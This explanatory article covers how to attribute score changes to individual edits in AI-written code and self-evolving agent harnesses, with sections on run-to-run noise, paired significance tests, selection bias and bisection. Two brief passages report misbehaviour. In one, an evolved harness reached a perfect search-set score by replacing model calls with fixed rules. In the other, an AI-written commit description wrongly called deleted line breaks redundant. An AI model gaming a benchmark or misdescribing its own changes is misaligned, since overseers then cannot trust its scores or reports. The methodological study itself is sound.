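# Finding out why an AI-written code change helped or hurt

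## What it means to say that an edit caused a change in performance

Causal attribution in software means finding out which part of a change to a program altered the program's performance, and how. Programmers do this whenever they look for the change that broke a build. This has become more common, and harder, since AI systems began to write changes, test them and keep the ones that score well, sometimes for a hundred rounds without a person reading the versions in between. The final program scores better but may differ from the original in dozens of places, and the score does not show which differences mattered.

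AI now writes most of the code at some leading laboratories. According to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leadership has also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Engineers direct and review much of this work, but the company also runs a test in which Claude works without human involvement. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model, and it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times that code. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Timing the code is enough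 to confirm such a speed-up, but not to find out which of the rewrites produced it.

### The edit-test-keep loop

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) breaks the process into five steps. The system picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, builds a prompt from it and a few others, and has a language model write a changed version. An evaluator then runs and scores that version, and the system adds the result to the database to guide its next choice. The chosen program is the parent, and the changed version is the child. A lineage is a chain of programs, each made by modifying the one before. Some lineages are only a handful of steps long, while others are much longer, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A modification is everything that differs between parent and child, and an edit is one separable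 change within it, whether to code, prompts, tools or settings.

The edited program may be a product, such as a packing algorithm, or part of the agent that makes products. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixing a bug, which changes the task's code, from improving an agent, which requires that the agent retain some update and do better work with it later. Much recent research modifies the agent's harness, the software (prompts, tools, memory, control code) through which a fixed language model acts. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

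*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model edits its own harness. The model attempts a set of tasks, and an evaluation system groups the failures by cause. The same model then reads those groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The system tests each edit and keeps it if it raises the number of passed tasks on at least one of two task sets and lowers it on neither. It then merges the kept edits into the next harness and repeats the process. The model, the computing budget and the evaluator stay the same throughout, so Zhang and colleagues attribute differences between versions to the harness.

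The search set contains the tasks whose results guide the proposal or selection of edits. The held-out set contains the tasks that play no part in either. Zhang and colleagues call one of their two task sets held-out because they never show the model its results, but scores on that set help decide which edits are kept, so by the definition above it belongs to the search set. *MemPro* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that modifies the memory software of AI agents, separates the two sets more strictly. Of the 1,540 questions in LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, it used 154 to guide the modifications and kept the other 1,386 for evaluation.

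### One edit can have several true effects

The causal effect of an edit is the difference in expected score between the program with the edit and the same program without it, for a stated set of tasks, a stated model and a stated budget. For the score itself, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, take the average reward over the tasks in the set, which is simply the share of tasks solved if each one earns 1 or 0. Write S(P) for the score of a program P that lacks the edit e. Then:

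effect of e in P = E[S(P + e)] − E[S(P)]

The E stands for expected value, the average over many repeated runs. The average is needed because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. An experimenter can run copies of the program with and without the edit on the same tasks, whereas a doctor testing a drug can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time.

One edit that Zhang and colleagues retained replaced the program's opening instruction. The old instruction was about inspecting the workspace and finding the smallest thing to change, and the new, longer one is about drafting the required output file early. The program "without the edit" is the one with the old instruction restored. Deleting the instruction altogether would give a third program and a different comparison.

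An example with invented numbers shows why the definition includes the surrounding program. In it, a harness for a file-editing agent is tested on 100 tasks, with a limit of 50 model calls per task. One edit adds a log of every file the agent has written. Another adds a guard that blocks the agent's command to finish until the required file is in the log. If there is no log, the guard lets every command through.

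| Program | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 |
| Original with log | 42 |
| Original with guard | 40 |
| Original with log and guard | 55 |

Adding the log to the original program raises the score by 2 tasks, but adding it to a program that already has the guard raises the score by 15. Adding the guard alone doesn't change the score, but adding it to a program that already has the log raises the score by 13. All four figures are correct because the edits interact, meaning that the effect of one edit depends on which others are present. The effect of the log therefore has no single value unless the rest of the program is specified.

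An edit's effect also depends on the test conditions. If a stronger model always wrote its file before finishing, the guard would have nothing to catch and its effect would be zero. With a limit of 10 calls, the guard might hurt performance by sending the agent back to work it has no calls left to complete. The choice of model can have a larger effect than anything else. Liu and colleagues ran the same evolved memory program with two models, and on questions about what the assistant had said earlier, it scored 60.71 with GPT-4o-mini and 98.21 with a Qwen3 model.

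*HookEvo* (2026) reports real results that closely resemble the case of the log and the guard. Its experiments let an AI system edit progressively more of a harness for ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. Performance rose by 6.12 points when the system could edit the harness to give the agent an updated inventory, as well as edit instruction text. It rose by another 62.08 points when the system could also make the harness use that inventory to permit or block the agent's next move. These figures compare harnesses evolved under different permissions, not one program with and without a single edit, so 62.08 points is not the effect of the block alone. Still, the block could hardly have worked without the inventory it relied on.

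Whether a change looks helpful also depends on the starting point. Lin and colleagues compare every child with both its parent and the seed program that the search began from. A child that scores below a strong parent can still be well ahead of the seed, so the last edit looks like a loss while the lineage looks like a success. Both can be true because the comparison with the seed covers every edit made along the way.

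### Whether, which and how

The claim that an edit "worked" conflates three questions: whether performance changed by more than the ordinary variation between runs, which edits changed it, and by what mechanism.

A search log in Lee and colleagues shows that the effect of a whole modification can differ from the effect of some of its parts. The starting harness passed 64.4% on TerminalBench-2, a set of tasks that an agent performs through a command line. The AI system proposing changes first stripped stray markers out of the terminal output, added a device to break the agent out of loops, and introduced a new prompt that told the agent to clean up, along with a checklist for verifying the work. The score fell to 58.9%. A second attempt kept the marker stripping and the new prompt but removed the step in which the agent confirms twice that it has finished, and scored 57.8%. After identifying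 what the two failures had in common, the proposer restored the old prompt, kept only the marker stripping and the loop breaker, and got 63.3%.

The version that scored 58.9% differs from the one that scored 63.3% only in having the new prompt material, so adding that material to the code fixes lowered the score by 4.4 points. The fixes alone lowered it by 1.1 points relative to the original, which is small enough to be noise. The proposer attributed the larger drop to the cleanup instructions, which it said had led the agent to delete things its tasks still needed. That is plausible, but restoring the old prompt removed the checklist as well as the cleanup instructions, so the score would have recovered whichever of them had caused the drop.

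It makes sense to ask whether the score changed before asking why. Ding and colleagues begin with a statistical test, and in 4 of their 25 experiments they stop there because the change in score was within noise. A round of changes with a poor total score may still include a useful edit. *DynaHarness* (2026), a paper on robot agents, describes a rejected round in which one of two changes had raised success with a microwave from 0% to 25%. Judging by the total alone would have meant keeping or reverting both changes, but comparing results situation by situation led to keeping one and reverting the other.

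### Why reading the code does not settle it

Reading the changed code is the obvious way to find out why a program got better, and it sometimes works. In one case from Ding and colleagues, a harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached a perfect score on its search set. Reading the code showed that it never called the language model and made every decision with fixed rules, which no score could have revealed. But a reader of those 503 lines still can't tell how many tasks depend on any particular rule, and most cases are less clear-cut.

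One reason is that a single change often contains several edits. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs containing more than 10,000 parent-to-child changes and had a language model label each change with one or more of nine types, such as bug fix, efficiency or tuning of numerical settings. Of these changes, 67.4% received at least two labels, which suggests that a typical step does more than one thing, although the edits may not be separable. The labels describe the type of change, not its effect on the score, and even the type is open to disagreement. On a sample of 200 changes, the model's labels exactly matched those of a person working blind 74.5% of the time.

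The loop itself can also bundle edits. Zhang and colleagues test each proposed edit separately against the current harness, then merge all the edits that pass. The merged harness is scored only at the start of the next round, when it is already the parent, and the algorithm has no step for rejecting it. Frameworks such as Agentic Harness Engineering, which evolves prompts, tools, skills and memory together, allow many such combinations. Better records do not solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues log which functions and constants changed at each step and how every metric moved, but if three functions changed at once, the log links the movement only to all three as a set.

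The code an edit adds or enables may also never run. One of the retained edits in Zhang and colleagues switches on a policy that had been off by default: after 50 tool messages, the harness sends the agent a message saying that it seems to be stuck and should take the smallest remaining step. If a task ends sooner, the model never receives the instruction. Another edit inserts a warning about missing files only after a tool has failed. Both edits look substantial, but how often either one runs depends on the tasks and the model.

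A model's response to new instructions is the hardest effect to predict from the text of an edit. In the TerminalBench-2 log, a harmless-looking instruction to clean up after oneself is the leading suspected cause of a loss of several points. Sensible edits can also have almost no effect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) studied an AI system as it revised prompts, tools and control code for command-line tasks. The edits were well reasoned, but the gains were marginal and a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved. Most edits recorded fixes that a competent agent could rediscover within a single attempt, so they saved time on tasks it could already do.

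The alternative to reading is to intervene by changing one thing, running the program again and comparing the results. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated one obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Pelleriti and colleagues built software for doing this to old search runs, so that researchers can test claims about mechanism experimentally.

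### Ablating the method and ablating the program

An ablation is an intervention that removes or disables part of a system to measure what changes. In work on self-modifying software, researchers can ablate either the method that produces edits or the program that the method produced. Papers mostly report ablations of the method, which are easy to mistake for evidence about the program.

In their main ablation, for example, Liu and colleagues compare MemPro with four reduced versions of itself on LoCoMo. The first could change prompts but not code. The second always built on the latest version, while the full system can return to any earlier one. The third stopped after one round, and the fourth made one edit per round with no chance to debug and revise it. All four did clearly worse than the full method. This comparison is useful to anyone building such a system, and so is a similar one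 by Lee and colleagues. On a text-classification task, their best accuracy was 41.3% when the proposer saw only past code and scores, and 56.7% when it could also read full records of past runs.

But none of these experiments removes an edit from a finished program. Forbidding code changes alters MemPro's whole search, which may then try prompt edits that the full method never tried. The search ends in a different program, not in MemPro's final program without its code edits. The experiment therefore measures the value of allowing code edits, averaged over whatever edits the search makes when they are allowed.

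Liu and colleagues also ablate the finished memory system, which looks things up by keyword, by similarity of meaning and by page number. With GPT-4o-mini, removing keyword matching lowered the score from 84.93 to 72.25, while removing similarity search lowered it to 82.57 and removing page lookup lowered it to 84.37. With the Qwen3 model, removing keyword matching lowered the score by 12.41 points, nearly the same as the 12.68 with GPT-4o-mini. These are causal effects in the sense defined above, but they are not effects of anything MemPro changed, because all three lookup methods were already in the starting program.

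For the edits that MemPro did make, the evidence is a series of rising scores. The starting program scored 77.33. The score rose to 79.10 with more direct answers to questions about time, 80.88 with merging memories differently for different types of question, 82.12 with explicit handling of counts and durations, 83.46 with a search depth that adapts to the question, and 84.93 with the key snippets placed first. The five steps add up to the full gain of 7.60 points, but they don't necessarily show how much each edit contributes by itself. Each step compares one best-so-far version with the next, which in a branching search may not have been made from it. Each step also measures an edit's effect only on top of the edits before it. Merging memories by question type added 1.78 points when it was introduced. In the finished program it might add much more, if the later handling of counts relies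 on it, or almost nothing, if later edits cover the same questions. Finding out would require running the finished program with that one edit reversed.

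## Checking that the score really changed

A program's scores with and without an edit will usually differ even if the edit does nothing. Before attributing the difference to the edit, an experimenter needs to know how much the score varies when the same code is run repeatedly.

### Why identical programs score differently

Much of the variation in score comes from the model. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list, so an agent can take different routes through the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects that an agent has to resolve. Each setup combined a model, a harness and a temperature. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

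Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 it should always choose the most likely one, but runs still varied because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens about a task in Django, a web framework, before the wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

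Those were open models, weaker than today's best, but not all newer models score more consistently. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents work on web applications over ten successive requests, ran the full evaluation three times for each of several commercial models. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, much larger than the 0.001 gap between their grades.

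Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than averages do. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two configurations of a web-development agent that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. With a different model, 12.7% flipped.

If the edited program trains a model, the training can add noise to the score, though sometimes very little. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve the code that trains a predictor of flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Retraining from a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, while the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents wrote. One or two training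 runs are therefore enough to score such a program, but comparing the agents that write them takes dozens of agent runs. With three agent runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Training can add more noise when the model is a neural network. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 experiment by Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times, changed only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random-number generator), and got substantially different results.

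The machine that runs the tests can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model, in one harness, on TerminalBench-2. The model scored 6 points higher with unlimited memory and processing power than when the system killed any task that exceeded its recommended allowance. Up to three times the allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent solved more tasks because it could install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Time limits can also affect scores. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not formally measure this.

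A difference between machines pushes scores in one direction, so if the child runs on a larger machine than the parent, averaging a hundred runs won't remove the machine's effect. Both should run under the same limits, and their runs should alternate so that a busy hour affects both.

Lastly, the tasks are only a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have chosen, so an edit that helps on these 100 might not help on another 100 of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which is the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

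### Counting repairs and breaks

Giving parent and child the same tasks removes much of the data noise, because a hard task is hard for both. The comparison then goes task by task. A task counts +1 if the child repaired it (the parent failed and the child passed), −1 if the child broke it, and 0 if the result stayed the same. With r tasks repaired and b broken out of N, the average of these values is the change in score:

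change = (r − b) / N

The squares of the values add up to r + b, so their variance is (r + b)/N − ((r − b)/N)². Dividing the variance by N and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured change and the true one:

standard error = √(r + b − (r − b)²/N) / N

This is the pass-or-fail case of the paired formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing language models.

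In a long series of self-modifications, one child repaired 7 tasks out of 58 and broke 6, a net gain of 1/58, or 1.7 points. The standard error is √(13 − 1/58)/58, or 6.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 13.9. The interval would be wider without pairing the results by task. If the parent had passed 29 tasks and the child 30, treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 9.3 points.

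The 45 tasks that did not flip don't show which program is better. If the edit made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to be a repair or a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test uses this to calculate the probability that chance alone would split the flips at least as unevenly as in the experiment. For a split of 7 and 6, that probability is 1, because 13 flips cannot divide more evenly. The exact version of the test matters when there are few flips. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, a typical comparison had only 18 flips, and resampling the whole set of tasks can make a handful of flips in one direction look like a stable effect.

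The coin-toss comparison also sets the smallest change the test can detect. Five flips in the same direction happen by chance 6% of the time, and six happen 3% of the time, so a test at the conventional 5% level needs at least six. With 58 tasks, an edit that breaks nothing must therefore gain at least 10 points. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) applied this reasoning to existing agent benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, the minimum is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so the test could not separate any two of them.

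### How many tasks a small gain requires

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) sets out the standard approximation for paired comparisons. Rearranged to give the number of tasks, it is:

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / δ²

In this formula, p is the share of tasks that flip and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. In the example, 13 of 58 tasks flipped, so p is 0.224. Detecting a true gain of 2 points therefore takes about 4,400 paired tasks (7.85 × 0.224 / 0.0004), 76 times as many as in the example.

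The share of tasks that flip affects how many tasks are needed, because the flips are the noise. If only 5% of tasks flipped, about 980 tasks would be enough to detect the same 2 points. An edit that leaves most tasks undisturbed is therefore easier to evaluate than a sweeping rewrite with the same average benefit. This advantage is limited because some tasks flip even without a relevant change. In *WatchPoint*, 11.5% did, and at that rate detecting 2 points would still take about 2,300 tasks.

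Small tests miss larger effects too. According to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a comparison on 60 tasks would detect a true improvement on 5% of them only 7.9% of the time, and reliable detection would take 157 tasks. This is far fewer than 4,400 because the gain is larger and the calculation assumes the edit breaks nothing. A change "within noise", like those in the four experiments that Ding and colleagues analysed no further, may therefore still be real. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the number of tasks used by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the one observed. An adequate test would reach 1. For the gain of 1.7 points, the result is 58 divided by about 5,900, or 0.01.

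### What repeated runs fix

Few benchmarks have 4,400 tasks, so experimenters run the same tasks several times instead. This reduces prediction noise, which is usually larger than data noise in a paired comparison. When Wang compared two training runs of a model on SWE-bench Verified, prediction noise was about six times data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models with one run each needed a difference of about 11 points for significance. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

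If all 13 flips in the example were prediction noise, running both programs ten times would cut the standard error from 6.2 points to 2.0, which is still as large as the gain. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take 76 runs of each program, which is again about 4,400 pairs of attempts.

Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at a similar total. In their typical setup, scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and they calculate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent over the 500 tasks, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36 runs. The totals are similar because the amount of noise is similar. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 22% of tasks, the same share that flipped in the example. An agent with that much noise could have produced all 13 flips without any edit.

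Even 76 runs would only establish that the edit helps on those 58 tasks. An analyst who treats the roughly 4,400 attempts as separate tasks will get a standard error that is too small. Averaging the attempts at each task and then comparing the 58 averages avoids this problem. The standard error can also be too small if the analyst treats related tasks as independent, since tasks drawn from one source may succeed or fail together. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

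Repeated testing also can't correct for an unlucky training run. If an edit changes training code, one seed can raise or lower the trained model's results on all the tasks at once, so the experimenter has to retrain with several seeds.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating runs, because it changes the agent under study. It can also increase the noise from the choice of tasks. Miller gives a hypothetical example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

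Practice is improving, although many comparisons still rest on one run. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) limits the number of runs by running each unmodified agent three times to estimate the noise, then running 15 modified setups once each and judging the results against that estimate. This assumes that the modifications do not change the noise. Three runs also give only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the estimated value or six times as large.

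### Why the best of many edits looks too good

The calculations so far apply to an edit chosen before anyone saw its score. A self-modifying system instead tests many edits and keeps the highest scorer, which favours edits whose scores were raised by chance. This selection bias is also called the winner's curse.

Suppose a system tests 20 edits that are all useless, and the noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best edit should therefore look 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points better than the parent. The more edits the system tests, the larger the illusion:

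| Useless edits tested | Expected apparent gain of the best, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 |

Real edits differ in their true effects, but the winner's lead is mostly real only if those differences are large compared with the noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the real share of the lead as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the noise. If the 20 edits had true effects averaging zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the share would be 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The winner would show a gain of about 5.9 points, of which about 0.6 would be real.

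The bias arises even with a single candidate if the system keeps it only when it appears to beat its parent. With noise of 3 points, an edit that lowers the true score by 3 points will still show a gain 16% of the time, and those apparent gains average 1.6 points.

Hu and Tang tested this on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into categories and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a search set that stayed the same throughout. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements. In the main experiment, the final score on a 16-item search set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With a 256-item search set, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

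Hu and Tang tried two stricter rules for keeping edits, but neither beat the simple rule over a whole run. One chose the winner on half of the search set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The other discounted each gain according to how rewrites had performed in a pilot run. It worked better to score the starting and final instructions separately at the end, on 64 items that had played no part in the selection. This removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

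Noise can also lead a strict rule to reject good edits. *HarnessX* (2026), which presents a system for evolving harnesses, requires that a new version not fail any task that an earlier one solved. If the parent has solved 40 tasks and succeeds on each 95% of the time, an exact copy of it would pass all 40 in only 13% of runs. A rule based on one attempt per task would therefore reject a harmless edit 87% of the time. Allowing two attempts per task, as *HarnessX* does on the GAIA benchmark, would reduce this to about 10%.

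### Retesting automatically designed scaffolds

Selection bias has affected published research on agents that design other agents. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined automatically designed scaffolds. A scaffold is much the same as a harness, and here it is a program that makes up to ten calls to a model to answer one question. The paper compared two elaborate search systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a simple baseline that asks a model for 50 scaffolds independently and keeps the best.

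The scaffolds directed GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold ran three times on every question during the search. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 AIME. For comparison, they wrote a majority-vote scaffold by hand, which runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

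All three search methods looked good on the 2024 questions, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 questions, where all three did worse than the majority vote. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop, because the majority vote lost only about 5%. To find out how much was luck, Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times on both sets. Accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had reported. Since the questions and scaffolds were the same, neither harder questions nor overfitting to the 2024 set can explain that part of the decline. With ten runs, the simple baseline's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared, since a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the baseline's.

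The amount of noise fits this explanation. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts per question. By the same scaling, the standard deviation with three attempts would be at least 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy, which is roughly the size of the extra drop.

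Giving every scaffold 60 attempts per question would take too much compute, so they propose an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold with fewer attempts, then retests only the most promising with more. Retesting the top 20% takes about half as much compute as giving every scaffold the larger test. They choose among the finalists by the probability that one run of a scaffold would beat one run of each rival, because a few freak results can inflate an average. For final results, they recommend at least 300 attempts in total, or ten per question here, with confidence intervals.

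The simple baseline with a cascade found a better scaffold than any of the searches found without a cascade. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote of ten, which required no search.

### When the score is a running time

Some edits are meant to make code faster and are scored by running time. Timing the finished code usually doesn't involve a language model, so it has no prediction noise, but small measured speed-ups can still turn out not to be real.

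In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan, Hauswirth and Sweeney showed that a program's speed can depend on where its code and data sit in memory. A processor fetches memory in fixed-size blocks, and a loop may run more slowly if its instructions straddle two blocks or its data compete for the same place in the cache. The operating system stores environment variables, such as the user's name, next to the program's working memory, so a longer user name can shift the program's data. The order in which the compiled files are linked shifts the code. When Mytkowicz and colleagues compared two levels of compiler optimisation, these shifts could determine whether the higher level seemed to help or hurt. They found the problem on every processor and compiler they tried, and none of the 133 papers they surveyed had dealt with it adequately.

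An edit can have the same side effect, since adding or deleting lines moves the code that follows. The edit does cause the resulting speed-up, but by moving code rather than through its logic, so the speed-up may disappear when the next edit moves the code again. Timing the same compiled program a thousand times does not reveal this, because the code has the same layout each time.

Curtsinger and Berger's tool Stabilizer (2013) repeatedly moves code and data to new random positions in memory while a program runs. Each run therefore averages over the effects of many layouts on speed, which makes ordinary statistical tests valid. They used it to test the optimisation levels of LLVM, a widely used compiler. The second level was significantly faster than the first, but they could not distinguish the third level's advantage over the second from noise.

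Today, careful experimenters more often vary the conditions from outside. They build parent and child several times with different link orders, start each build many times, alternate between the two on one otherwise idle machine, and report a confidence interval for the ratio of their times. These precautions hardly matter for a fifty-fold speed-up like the one in Anthropic's test of Claude, but they matter a great deal when a system searches for small gains. If layout adds 1% of noise to each timing, the best of 100 useless rewrites will look about 2.5% faster.

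## Splitting a large change and finding the edits that matter

Once repeated runs have confirmed that a child outscores its parent, the experimenter can look for the edits responsible. This requires edits that can be applied or left out separately, but AI-written modifications are rarely divided that way. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 131 modifications that a Claude Opus 4.6 agent had made to Python projects. The medians were seven changed files, 350 added lines and 26 deleted lines.

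### Cutting a modification into edits

The quickest way to split a large change is by its text. Version-control systems such as Git store a program's history as commits, each a saved set of changes, so if the agent committed its work in stages, each commit can serve as an edit. Otherwise, software can split the change by file, by function, or by hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines).

These cuts are easy to automate, but they often fall in the wrong place. Adding a log of written files might require a new function in one file and a call to it in another. Cutting by file separates these into two pieces that do nothing on their own, while several unrelated edits in a third file may stay together. Cutting more finely does not solve this. Jiang and colleagues took the tests that each modification newly made pass and assigned each test to the piece after which it kept passing. Cutting by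 hunk gave about 30 pieces per modification, but on average 61% of the newly passing tests still belonged to a single piece.

The alternative is to split the change by behaviour, grouping all the edits that serve one purpose wherever they sit in the code. Jiang and colleagues built RucTangle, a tool in which an AI agent reads the project and proposes the groups. It produced about 9 groups per modification, and the group with the most newly passing tests had 55% of them on average.

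The most convenient harness edits to test are those with their own switches, because an experimenter can run any combination of them without changing the code. One example is the message to a stuck agent that Zhang and colleagues' system turned on in the settings.

### Edits that need each other

Some combinations of edits will not run. Jiang and colleagues give a simplified example of a program that has a list of storage systems and a setting that names the default one. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list, and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". If only one of these edits is applied, the program crashes on loading because the default is not in the list. A third edit changes the logging level and works with or without the others, so four of the eight possible combinations crash.

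RucTangle deals with this by applying its groups one at a time and checking after each one that the project's tests still load. If they don't, it tries another order, then has the agent regroup the edits, and as a last resort merges neighbouring groups. All 131 of its histories, with a median of eight groups, ran at every step. When the same changes were split by file, only 72.5% of the histories ran at every step, and when they were split by hunk, 62.6% did.

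That check covers only one order of application, though. The search procedures described below may apply group 5 without groups 1 to 4, and the resulting program may not load. Such a crash shows that an edit depends on another edit that is missing. An experimenter who records the crash as a score of zero will credit the missing edit with the whole program's performance.

### Bundled changes and what reviewers do with them

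People bundle changes too. Software researchers call a commit tangled if it mixes unrelated purposes, such as a bug fix and a cleanup of old code. They usually start from Herzig and Zeller's 2013 study of five Java projects. According to *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020), that study found that about 15% of bug fixes were tangled, which linked at least 16.5% of source files to the wrong bug reports. Later counts vary widely. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) describes one study that found 297 tangled commits among 1,296 bug fixes, and another that found tangling in more than half of the fixes the researchers could classify. According to *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, by Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015), tangling makes a change harder to review and undo. Their tool sorted recorded changes into separate tasks with a median success rate of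 91% but an average of 75%.

Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that agent-written patches on SWE-bench Verified are twice as large as human ones. Agents usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that one public dataset, AIDev, holds 932,791 of them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) drew 11,048 closed requests in well-known projects from that dataset, of which maintainers had merged 6,774. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Destefanis and colleagues found larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. Size may not be the cause, since larger changes may come from harder tasks.

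Review of agent-written code is becoming normal, but review records seldom help to find which edit made a change succeed or fail. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. Much of that review is automated. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt agents. Human and automated reviewers both accept or reject the whole pull request, and in one study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites, most rejected requests closed without a comment on any particular line.

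### Bisection

If the edits have a fixed order, as in a lineage, the standard method is bisection. It starts from an early version known to be good and a later one known to be bad. The experimenter tests the version halfway between them. If that version is good, the problem started later, and if it is bad, the problem started there or earlier. Each test eliminates half of the remaining versions, so finding the first bad version among 100 takes at most 7 tests. The same search finds the version at which a score first rose.

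Halving is the best strategy only if every version is equally likely to have introduced the bug. *BISCEPTER* (2026) found that in three large systems, the most recent 0.69% of commits had introduced half of the bugs. Choosing which version to test by probability instead of position saved about a quarter of the steps on average.

Jiang and colleagues took 453 AI-written changes that had broken tests, split each one with RucTangle, and bisected the pieces. They then gave the suspect piece and the split history to another model for repair. The repair success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four further models, two improved, one didn't change and one did slightly worse. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of bisection from that of the split history.

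In one case, bisection found the commit that had deleted some necessary line breaks, but the AI-written description of that commit called them redundant. This description hindered one repair attempt, in which the model kept proposing to restore the line breaks and then returning to the description, until it ran out of steps without changing anything.

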